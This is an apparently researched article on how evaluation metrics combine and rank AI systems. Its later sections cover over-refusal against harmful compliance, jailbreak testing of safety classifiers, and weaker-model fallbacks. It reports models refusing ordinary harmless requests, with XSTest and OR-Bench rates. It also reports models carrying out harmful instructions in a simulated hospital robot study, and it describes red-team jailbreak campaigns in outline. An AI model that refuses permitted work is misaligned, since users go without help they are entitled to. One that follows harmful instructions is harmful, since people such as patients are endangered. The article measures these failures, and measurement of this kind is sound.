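| System | Recall | Specificity | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.875 | 1.000 | 0.938 | 0.935 | 0.933 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.000 | 0.833 | 0.917 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.208 | 0.604 | 0.456 | 0.345 |
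| Coin toss | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Flags everything | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The choice hardly affects the first two models, which do well on both sides, but it matters a great deal for lopsided systems. The arithmetic mean gives 0.5 to a checker that flags everything, the same score as a coin toss. This tie makes sense because both have a *J* of zero. The geometric and harmonic means give zero to a system that fails completely on one side, but they still give 0.5 to a coin toss. They therefore rank GPT-4o mini below a coin toss, even though all ten items that GPT-4o mini cleared were clean and a coin's verdicts are worthless.

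Under the geometric and harmonic means, the exchange rate λ varies with recall and specificity. For small changes, λ is recall / specificity under the geometric mean and the square of that ratio under the harmonic mean. The harmonic mean gives a λ of about 0.77 for Gemini and 23 for GPT-4o mini. At that rate, cutting GPT-4o mini's false-positive rate by one point would raise the score as much as a 23-point gain in recall, though its recall is already at its maximum.

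HiveTrace's *Methodology* describes a leaderboard of guardrail models, which screen content for harmful requests. The leaderboard takes the harmonic mean of recall and specificity on each dataset, then the harmonic mean across datasets on the same topic, and finally the geometric mean across topics. This is meant to stop good results on easy datasets from hiding a failure elsewhere. The method is sensible for a product that becomes unusable if it blocks nearly everything or nearly nothing, but a poor result on one dataset can largely determine a model's rank. HiveTrace also plots the two error rates separately, so users can see which one lowered the score.

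### Metrics in different units

Recall and specificity are both shares, but accuracy and money have no common unit. Evaluators often rescale each metric so that the best system in the comparison gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The exchange rate then depends on which systems happen to take part. Suppose three systems, X, Y and Z, take a test, and a fourth, W, joins later:

| System | Accuracy | Cost per task | Average score without W | Average score with W |
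|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | $4 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Y | 80% | $2 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Z | 60% | $5 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| W | 60% | $20 | | 0.00 |

Adding W to the comparison moves X ahead of Y, although neither has changed. X costs $2 more than Y and is 10 points more accurate. Without W, the cost scale covers $3 and the accuracy scale 30 points, so a dollar counts as much as 10 points of accuracy, and X's extra cost outweighs its higher accuracy. W extends the cost scale to $18, so a dollar counts for only 1.7 points, and X's higher accuracy outweighs its extra cost. Evaluators can prevent such reversals by fixing the ends of each scale before the test, though the ends they choose still determine how many points of accuracy a dollar counts for.

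Metrics that measure nearly the same thing also distort an average. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six benchmarks. Scores on two of them, BBH and MMLU-Pro, had a correlation of 0.96 across models, so the average in effect counted one ability twice. With randomly drawn weights, the top model changed 38% of the time. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st of 4,576 on the mathematics benchmark.

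An average of two conflicting metrics may represent neither. If their correlation across systems is ρ, no average with positive weights can have a correlation above √((1 + ρ) / 2) with both. In a subset of 188 models, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of −0.64 between the mathematics benchmark and a test of multi-step reasoning, which puts the limit at 0.42. Across all 4,576 models, the correlation was about +0.5, which puts the limit at about 0.87. A composite that works well across a broad range of models can therefore work poorly for the closely matched ones a buyer is choosing between.

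Weights matter little when the metrics rank the models similarly. *StoreBench* (2026) tests AI agents that run an online shop and gives 70% of the weight to business results, 20% to reliability and 10% to continuity. The top four of the seven models and the last one kept their ranks both when the weight on reliability was doubled and when only business results counted. The published scores imply that the top four have the same order on reliability as on business results, so shifting weight between those two could not reorder them. *FinTrace* (2026) scores 13 models on financial tasks with nine metrics and tested the ranking by dropping each metric in turn. The ranking that changed most still had a rank correlation of 0.974 with the original, which corresponds to one swapped pair of models out of 78.

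A ranking can also barely change under one new set of weights and change a lot under another. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) scored 37 language models on how well they imitate survey respondents. The ranking under its default weights had a correlation of 0.99 with the ranking under equal weights, but only 0.50 with the ranking when just two of the components counted. An evaluator who tried only equal weights would have concluded that the ranking was robust. Evaluators choose a counter-metric because it may conflict with the quality score, so they have less reason than most to expect a stable ranking.

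### The same outputs under another rule

A composite also needs a rule for combining results across tasks, and here too the rule can change the ranking while every output stays the same. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, studied two benchmarks in which coding agents try to make programs run faster. Both compare an agent's change with a reference solution that had already sped up the program, but they score it differently:

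- GSO counts the share of tasks in which the agent's program is correct and at least as fast as the reference. A smaller speedup earns nothing.
- SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speedup by the reference speedup, raises any ratio below 0.001 to 0.001, and takes the harmonic mean over all tasks.

Eight agents, each built on a different model, appeared on both leaderboards. The last column of the table shows the SWE-fficiency ranking with the lowest possible ratio set to 0.5.

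| Model | Rank on GSO | Rank on SWE-fficiency | SWE-fficiency with a floor of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The official GSO and SWE-fficiency rankings order 9 of the 28 pairs of agents differently. Chen and colleagues re-scored the stored outputs to separate the effect of the scoring rule from that of the tasks. The rankings differed on 6 pairs when GSO's rule was used on both sets of tasks, and on 11 when SWE-fficiency's rule was used on both. The scoring rule therefore accounts for part of the difference, and the tasks account for the rest.

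SWE-fficiency's rule has such a large effect on scores because a harmonic mean gives failures heavy weight. The score is the number of tasks divided by a sum, and each task adds 1 divided by its ratio to that sum. A task adds 1 if the agent matches the reference speedup, 0.5 if it doubles it, and 1,000 if it fails and is scored at the floor. Each agent's ten worst tasks, out of 498, made up between 58.5% and 82.8% of its sum. For Claude Opus 4.5, a single task made up 33.6%, and leaving it out would raise the score from 0.225 to about 0.34.

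Raising the floor to 0.5 limits the damage from any one task to one extra unit. It changes six of the eight ranks and brings the ranking much closer to GSO's, with only 3 pairs ordered differently. Chen and colleagues don't propose 0.5 as the correct floor, and they accept that a benchmark may punish severe failures heavily. A company that can't tolerate one disastrous slowdown may prefer the official rule. But someone who reads the leaderboard as a measure of typical performance will misunderstand it.

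A rule can also change the scores greatly without changing the order. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) re-scored three benchmarks that apply several checks to each task. One, HarveyAI-Lab, has 1,000 legal tasks with about 60 checks each. Agents passed an average of 29.27% of the checks, but they passed every check in only 0.17% of attempts. Even an agent that passed each check with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, would complete only about 5% of such tasks.

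| Benchmark | All checks passed | Average share of checks passed | At least half passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarveyAI-Lab | 0.17% | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| TheAgentCompany | 15.1% | 34.0% | 35.2% |
| τ²-bench | 80.0% | 89.2% | 98.5% |

The first two scores ranked the agents in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.975 on every benchmark, although HarveyAI-Lab had only five agents and τ²-bench seven. Either score could have been used to choose between these agents, but 0.17% and 29.27% would give very different impressions to someone deciding whether to let an agent do legal work unsupervised.

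### Letting the metrics vote

Ranking the systems on each metric and treating each metric as a voter avoids having to combine different units. In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) described averaging as following "unspoken utilitarian principles" and proposed several voting rules for benchmarks to replace it.

With one quality score and one counter-metric, a vote settles very little. If one system dominates the other, nobody needed a vote, and if neither does, the result is a tie of one to one. With three metrics there is always a majority when no scores are equal, but the majorities can contradict one another. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, give a real case from a test of formal logic, with accuracy as the quality score and time and answer length as costs:

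| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. No ranking can place each model above the one it beats on two of the three metrics. Gordienko and colleagues searched through sets of three metrics and found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a large test of knowledge.

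The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule is free of such defects. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, applied the theorem to benchmarks, with tasks as the voters and models as the candidates. A method that uses only each task's ranking of the models, and always produces an overall ranking, can't meet all of these conditions:

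- It accepts any combination of rankings of three or more models.
- If every task ranks model A above model B, the overall ranking does too.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the tasks order those two, whatever other models take part.
- No single task always determines the result.

Many benchmarks rank models by win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, so the relative ranking of two models can depend on which other models are included. Zhang and Hardt illustrate this with three models and nine tasks. Four tasks rank the models 1, 2, 3, three rank them 2, 3, 1, and two rank them 3, 1, 2. Models 1 and 2 each win ten comparisons and tie for first place. Suppose a fourth model is added that loses to model 1 on six tasks and to model 2 on all nine. Model 2 then leads model 1 by 19 wins to 16, although the order of the original three models is the same on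 every task.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averages of scores, because an average uses the size of the differences between scores as well as their order. But averages are sensitive to scale, and Zhang and Hardt measured how much this affects rankings. They mixed random labels into the tasks of seven benchmarks. This narrows the gaps between models on a task without changing their order, so it acts like giving the task less weight. They then searched for the mixture that changed the overall ranking most. The more the models' relative performance varied across a benchmark's tasks, the further the overall ranking could move, with a correlation of 0.96 on one measure of movement and 0.77 on another. The search looked for the worst case, so ordinary changes would usually move a ranking less.

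Arrow's proof requires a method that works for every possible combination of rankings, but real metrics don't produce all of them. Gordienko and colleagues identify patterns that rule out cycles when the number of metrics is odd. In one pattern, the models can be placed along a line, for example from small to large, so that each metric ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. They tested 83 sets of models and found that majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 100% of cases with three accuracy metrics, in 99.94% with two accuracy metrics and one efficiency metric, and in 80.84% with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics.

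The 99.94% figure is less encouraging than it looks because the accuracy metrics are close variants of one another. Two of them will usually agree and outvote the efficiency metric, so the result is consistent mostly because efficiency has little influence. When conflicts remain, Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking whether one model beats every other and, if none does, reporting the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Of 80 datasets from the OpenML collection, 40 had a consistent ranking, another 21 had an overall winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 had a shortlist smaller than the full set of models.

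### The case for a single number

Someone who needs one system still has to choose among those on the Pareto frontier. Zellinger and Thomson (2025) make this objection in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* and propose a composite in dollars, which adds the model's fee for a query to a price for each second of waiting, each error and each refusal to answer. Suppose one model charges $0.01 per query and makes errors on 10% of them, and another charges $0.10 and makes errors on 5%. The cheaper model is better if an error costs $1 ($0.11 against $0.15 per query), but the more expensive one is better if an error costs $100 ($5.10 against $10.01).

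This composite is easier to defend than an average with equal weights because its exchange rates are factual claims that others can dispute. For a wrong medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson multiply a typical malpractice payout of $500,000 by a chance of about 1 in 1,500 that an error leads to a lawsuit, which gives $333. This estimate covers only the provider's legal losses and leaves out harm to patients who never sue, so a hospital that used it would accept far too many errors. But because the calculation is explicit, a critic can point to the missing term and add it. Nobody can check the exchange rate that a buyer implicitly applies when weighing the two numbers by instinct.

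Training also needs a single target. A training algorithm needs a rule for whether a change to the model is an improvement, and two separate numbers don't provide one when recall and false positives rise together. A developer can instead maximise recall subject to a limit on false positives, but this is often equivalent to maximising a single combined score. Zellinger and Thomson show that, under certain mathematical conditions, every such limit corresponds to some price on false positives.

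Long tables of separate metrics also make selective quotation easy. If ten equally good systems compete on ten unrelated metrics, each system has a 65% chance of coming first on at least one, and its developer can advertise that result. A composite score announced before the test makes this harder, but only if the developer can't choose the weights afterwards.

Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, found a related problem with tests that developers use repeatedly. They simulated an attacker who submits thousands of random combinations of two models, learns which ones did well, and builds a final entry from them. In one condition, the attacker saw only new records on the overall score. In another, which reported the frontier, the attacker saw the results of every entry that no earlier one dominated. The final entry came first on the reused questions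 but not on fresh ones in 49% of trials with the single score and 95% with the frontier. When there are more ways to be the best, an attacker learns more about the particular questions in the test. These were deliberate attacks on benchmarks with five to ten metrics, and the paper leaves open how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

A shorter table is a possible compromise. *Metritocracy* (Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for choosing a small set of metrics that represents a larger one. With 100 metrics and a group size of 10, for example, a model that comes first on 23 of them must come first on at least two in the smaller set. In its basic form, this guarantee protects views that at least ten metrics share, so a lone counter-metric among 99 quality scores could be dropped. A paired evaluation would need another version that the paper describes, in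 which the evaluator names groups of metrics that must be included.

### Stated rates and minimum standards

An evaluator who wants a composite score can state its exchange rate in terms that users can judge, such as "a false accusation is as bad as three missed faults, and one item in ten is faulty". The net-benefit formula then gives a λ of 3 × 9, or 27. With that λ, GPT-4.1 mini would score −3.5 in the backtest test, well below the score of zero for flagging nothing.

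If users disagree about the rate, the evaluator can report results for a range of rates, as a decision curve does. Someone who knows only that λ is between 1 and 5 can still prefer Gemini to GPT-4.1 mini. Zellinger and Thomson recommend such tables for uncertain prices and note that the best model often stays the same over a wide range.

A minimum standard instead requires a system to reach a set level on one metric before the other counts. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) applies this rule to individual answers. The benchmark asks models to answer 1,719 requests using only a supplied document. Judge models first disqualify any answer that doesn't sufficiently address the request, then check whether the document supports everything in the remaining answers. Without the first step, a model could score well with short, evasive answers, which contain few claims that could be wrong.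 But the final score is still one number, so a low score alone doesn't show whether a model was evasive or inaccurate.

When a standard such as a 5% limit on false positives applies to a whole system, a system at 4.9% passes and one at 5.1% fails, no matter how many more faults the second one finds. Few tests are large enough to measure such a difference. With only 48 clean backtests, even the perfect results of Gemini and DeepSeek don't show that they meet a 5% limit. An evaluator who sets a limit should also say whether the measured rate or the upper end of its interval has to meet it.

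Limits and exchange rates can lead to different choices. Suppose we add a checker E, with a recall of 75% and a false-positive rate of 12%, to checkers A and B from the first section, which have recalls of 90% and 70% and false-positive rates of 20% and 5%. No other checker dominates E, but no λ makes it the best, because it beats B only when λ is below 0.71 and A only when λ is above 1.88. Someone with a 15% limit on false positives would still choose E, because it has the highest recall within the limit. That person could do better by sending a random 45% of items to A and the rest to B, for an expected recall of 79% and a false-positive rate of 11.75%. Random assignment would be hard to justify to anyone whose work went to the harsher checker, so in practice E may be the right choice.

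Whichever method evaluators use, readers can combine the results in their own way if they are published separately. A weighted average requires only the mean of each component, and *StoreBench* recalculates its ranking from those means alone. Other rules require more detailed results, and Chen and colleagues could apply GSO's rule to SWE-fficiency only because the result for every task was public.

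## Does refusing more harmful requests mean refusing more harmless ones?

An instruction or threshold that makes a model stricter usually leads it to refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. Across different models the link is much weaker, and some models rarely refuse harmless requests or fulfil harmful ones. Evaluators measure the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, and the harmful compliance rate, which is the share of harmful requests that it fulfils. Lower is better for both, so a trade-off appears as a negative correlation between them.

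### Measuring the two errors

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, 25 for each of ten kinds of resemblance. Some use a word that can also have a violent meaning, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. Others ask about violence in video games, historical atrocities or the private details of fictional characters. The researchers changed as few words as possible to turn these into 200 harmful questions, such as one about killing a person. There are fewer harmful questions because some are paired with two harmless ones.

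They read every response themselves and separated full refusals from partial ones, in which a model both refuses and answers. The table shows their results. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message.

| Model | Harmless, fully refused | Harmless, partly refused | Harmful, fully refused | Harmful, fully answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% | 99.5% | 0% |
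| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14.0% | 15.6% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% | 64.0% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% | 97.5% | 0.5% |

Llama 2's over-refusal rate with its original prompt is 38% counting only full refusals and 59.6% including partial ones. One automatic method, which searched for typical refusal phrases, gave a rate of 48.4%. It also wrongly counted GPT-4's answer to a question about disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal, because the answer opened with "I'm sorry". All the methods ranked the five versions in the same order on harmless questions, so the choice of method affects the size of the rate more than the comparison between versions.

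XSTest soon became easy for newer models. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 3 70B answered nearly all of XSTest's harmless questions, and it introduces a much larger, machine-generated test. A lightly moderated model wrote harmful requests in ten categories and rewrote each as five requests that should be harmless but might still provoke a refusal. Three other models then voted on whether each rewritten request was harmless. This produced 80,000 harmless prompts. The test also includes a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused, and a separate set of 600 toxic prompts to catch models that answer everything.

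Some of the prompts labelled harmless are probably harmful. In a comparison with expert labels, the three voting models accepted 16% of toxic prompts. Cui and colleagues calculate that if a tenth of the rewritten prompts were toxic, 1.8% of those that passed the vote would be. They think fewer than a tenth were toxic, but even a rate of 0.9% after the vote would leave about 700 toxic prompts among the 80,000. A good model should refuse these, and the hard subset consists of prompts that models refused, so mislabelled prompts may be much more common there than in the full set.

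Over-refusal rates also depend on how hard the prompts are. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the full set and 99.8% of the hard subset. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs from an Unveiling Perspective* (2025) describes a test of prompts close to the boundary between what models answer and what they refuse. On average, models refused these prompts much more often than OR-Bench's ordinary ones. An over-refusal rate on such a test can only be compared with another model's rate on the same prompts. A rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model will refuse one in five of users' harmless requests.

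### A strong correlation in 2024 and almost none in 2026

Cui and colleagues tested 32 models and found that those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. They concluded that most models simply trade over-refusal for safety. The correlation becomes −0.89 if one counts the toxic prompts a model failed to refuse, so that both measures count errors.

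Al Hasan and Biswas reached a very different conclusion in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, their audit of 21 models with downloadable weights. On OR-Bench, the correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance was −0.03. Six of the models show how widely the pairs varied:

| Model | Over-refusal rate | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.04% | 13.79% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.17% | 0.00% |
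| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-7B fit a trade-off between answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. But Qwen-2.5-7B made very few errors of either kind, and Airavata, an Indian model, made many of both. Qwen-2.5-32B dominates 18 of the other 20 models, meaning it does at least as well on both kinds of error and better on at least one. Choosing among these models would therefore involve little trade-off.

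The choice of prompts is one of several differences between the two studies that help to explain the gap between −0.89 and −0.03. The 2024 figure comes from the hard subset, on which over-refusal ranged from 3% to 99.8%. Cui and colleagues caution that selecting prompts because models refused them amplifies the results, and that the full set is a better guide to normal use. The margins of error in the 2026 audit imply that it used about 80,000 harmless prompts, which is the full set.

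The studies also scored responses to harmful requests differently. Cui and colleagues counted only refusals as successes, while Al Hasan and Biswas also accepted harmless answers, such as one that corrects a prejudiced assumption in the question. When only refusals count, a general tendency to refuse raises both the success rate on harmful requests and the refusal rate on harmless ones, whether or not the model can tell the two apart. Accepting harmless answers makes it easier to do well on both measures, because a model can avoid harm without refusing.

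A third explanation is that one unusual model, Airavata, distorts the 2026 figure. That figure is a Pearson correlation, which takes account of how far each model lies from the average, and Airavata's over-refusal rate is almost four times the next highest. Without Airavata, the published rates give a correlation of −0.40. A rank correlation, the kind used in 2024, is −0.31 across all 21 models. With so few models, neither result can be reliably distinguished from zero, though both suggest a trade-off. The audit is good evidence that the correlation is much weaker than −0.89, but it gives little reason to conclude that there is no correlation at all.

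Errors in measuring harmful compliance could also hide a relation with over-refusal, because random errors in one measure pull its correlation with any other toward zero. Two judge models scored the responses, and their rates correlated at 0.99 for over-refusal but only 0.36 for harmful compliance. The judges disagreed mostly about answers with disclaimers or indirect help.

A model's refusal rate on harmless prompts can vary greatly between tests. Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench but apparently only 7 of the 250 in XSTest, or 2.8%. The audit gives the XSTest rate as 1.56%, but all its XSTest rates are multiples of 1/450, which suggests that Al Hasan and Biswas divided by all 450 prompts, including the harmful ones.

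A model can also be both too strict and too lenient about the same subject. On ToxiGen, a set of statements about social groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. It also complied more often with toxic prompts about Jewish people, at 0.19% compared with 0.11% for toxic prompts overall. The second difference is small, but changing the refusal threshold could not reduce both errors.

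### Stricter settings and better models

A trade-off within each model need not produce a correlation across models, because models also differ in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose two models each have a lenient and a strict setting:

| Version | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model M, lenient | 80% | 5% |
| Model M, strict | 95% | 20% |
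| Model N, lenient | 95% | 1% |
| Model N, strict | 99% | 5% |

Making either model stricter raises both of its refusal rates. But the correlation between the two rates across all four versions is only 0.14, because N is better than M at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If the models were equally good at this and differed only in strictness, the correlation would be strong. A high correlation like the one from 2024 therefore suggests that the models differed more in strictness than in this ability, at least on those prompts.

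Testing the same model with and without a system prompt is more direct because the underlying model doesn't change. In XSTest, a safety prompt cut the share of harmful questions that Mistral 7B fully answered from 64% to 3.5%, while full or partial refusals of harmless questions rose from 1.6% to 18.8%. Removing Llama 2's system prompt reduced full refusals of harmless questions from 38% to 14%, and the model still fully answered none of the harmful ones. On this test, the extra refusals caused by Llama 2's prompt had almost no safety benefit. Harder or more varied harmful questions might have shown one, and Röttger and colleagues say that their harmful set is not a full test of safety.

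Cui and colleagues gave four models a system prompt that told them to be helpful and safe. All four refused more of both the toxic and the harmless prompts, but the ratio between the two increases varied widely. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate rose by about 35 percentage points on toxic prompts and about 55 points on the hard subset of harmless ones. For Mistral Large, the increases were about 20 and 10 points. An operator therefore can't use one model's results to predict how many more harmless prompts another model will refuse under a stricter system prompt.

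Successive releases of a model may become more lenient, better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or both. GPT-3.5 Turbo's over-refusal rate on the hard subset fell from 57.4% in the first version to 12.7% in the third, but its refusal rate for toxic prompts also fell, to 62%, which looks like a move along a trade-off. GPT-4 models had over-refusal rates similar to the third version's, between 6.7% and 13.0%, but refused considerably more toxic prompts, which a change in strictness alone can't explain.

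In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) had 72 language models control a robot in a simulated hospital room and gave each one 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. Another model rewrote each instruction as a harmless one of similar length and structure. The models carried out or otherwise mishandled 54.4% of the harmful instructions on average and refused 11.9% of the harmless ones.

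Across all 72 models, the rank correlation between violations and refusals of harmless instructions was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. It was −0.89 within the seven Claude models and −0.82 within the seven Gemini models, so in both families, models with fewer violations tended to refuse more harmless instructions. The Claude family had the fewest violations, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of harmless instructions, more than any other Claude model.

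These family results are only suggestive. Nakao and Takemoto examined the two families after noticing the pattern and did not correct for the number of comparisons. Seven models is also a small sample. Models in a family differ in size and generation, so comparing them is not the same as changing one model's threshold. However, they were probably trained more similarly than models from different companies, and a trade-off is easier to see when ability varies less.

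Some models in the same study did badly at both tasks. Llama 3.2 3B refused 57% of the harmless instructions, although every Llama model also failed on more than 60% of the harmful ones. A reminder to act responsibly raised the over-refusal rate of MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, from 7.0% to 96.3%, but the model still violated medical ethics on at least 71.9% of the harmful instructions. A reader who saw only its over-refusal rate might have assumed that it had become safe.

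### Protection, refusals and computing cost

Developers can also run separate classifiers that block harmful exchanges, whatever the main model would have answered. The classifiers use computing power on every conversation, so the extra computation becomes a third measurement alongside the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests. Anthropic has published all three for its Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to stop jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards). It trains the classifiers on examples generated from written rules about allowed and forbidden content.

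*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that its first prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. In more than 3,000 estimated hours of attempts, 183 active testers found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. An improved version refused about 1.74% of traffic and let through fewer attacks than the prototype in a sample of the testers' prompts. Those prompts were probably an easier test for the improved version, because the testers had aimed them at the prototype.

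For another version, which covered chemical weapons, the researchers set a limit on over-refusal and then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within it. Under this limit, the classifiers could raise the refusal rate by at most half a percentage point on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats, and by at most five points on OR-Bench.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the results for that version, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives those for its 2026 successor:

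| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Jailbreak success fell from 86% to 4.4% on 10,000 synthetic prompts | Human testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts |
| Refusals | 0.38 percentage points more in a sample of 5,000 conversations | 0.05% of queries in one month of traffic |
| Extra computation | 23.7% | About 1% |

The second version looks better in every row, but each row compares different measurements. The tests of protection used synthetic prompts for one version and human testers for the other. The increase of 0.38 points corresponds to 19 of the 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant. The 0.05% is the flag rate from a December 2025 trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, so it includes any harmful queries that the system would refuse. The 1% is an estimated cost on traffic to another model, Claude Opus 4.0.

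Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, provide a closer comparison, with four systems that include their own implementation of the previous generation:

| System | Computing cost relative to the previous generation | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production queries refused |
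|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final 2026 system | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

By this measure, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The final system still dominates the previous generation but not the two-classifier system, which refused fewer queries, though it cost about eight times as much to run.

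The protection figures are based on very few serious vulnerabilities. A vulnerability counted as serious if one attack produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation, 5 in 569,000 on the two-classifier system and 1 in 198,000 on the final one. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 on average, and testers would find one or none about 12% of the time. The counts alone don't establish that the final system is the most robust, though it may well be. The testers' questions and rewards also changed between rounds.

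The final system saves computation by checking most traffic with only a small probe. The probe reads the main model's internal activity during every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The two scores together then determine whether the system refuses. A false positive from the probe therefore leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so the probe's threshold can be low enough to catch most harmful exchanges without annoying many users.

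An average over all traffic can also hide frequent refusals for a few users. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in false positives was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. A chemist could have had many harmless questions refused while the overall rate barely changed.

### When a weaker model answers instead

This happened on a larger scale with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When they flagged a request in Anthropic's own apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the app notified the user. Anthropic said these fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It also said it had deliberately made the safeguards cautious, so they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

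The 5% figure mixes correct flags with false positives and averages over people with very different needs. Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology requests so it could release the model sooner for other uses. A biology student would therefore see a fallback for most questions, while a programmer might never see one. A fallback is better for the user than a refusal because the user still gets an answer. That answer may be worse, but neither the over-refusal rate nor the harmful compliance rate has a category for worse answers.

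Outside evaluators had to decide whether Fable 5 should get credit for such answers. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, Artificial Analysis found fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index and included Opus 4.8's answers in Fable 5's score. Vals AI published two scores, one that included the fallback answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Its overall index was nearly the same either way, at 75.14% with fallbacks and 74.92% without. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, counting refusals as failures lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and the rank from 2nd to 94th. About two-fifths of the correct answers in the higher score had therefore come from Opus 4.8.

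Both scores accurately describe something a customer could buy. The higher one applies to people who use an app with automatic fallback, and the lower one to developers who use the model through Anthropic's API and haven't turned the fallback on. Reporting only a blended score would suggest that Fable 5 itself was excellent at science questions it wasn't allowed to answer.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reports separately on the tasks that Fable 5 handled without help. It passed 22.8% of these, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8 and 23.8% for GPT-5.5. This is closer to a measure of the model's own ability, but only on the kinds of task that its classifiers don't divert. Science tasks were more likely to be diverted, so the selection isn't random, and the 22.8% should be compared only with other models' results on the same tasks.

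Measuring the false positives of Fable 5's safety classifier requires harmless requests and a control. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes an outside test that gave academic multiple-choice questions from MMLU to both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Comparing the two helps separate refusals caused by Fable 5's classifier from those another model would also make. The results apply only to the day of the test, because Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model.

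Anthropic did so within two months. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic had rewritten the rules in more detail, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Ordinary questions about symptoms or laboratory results would now usually reach Fable 5, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

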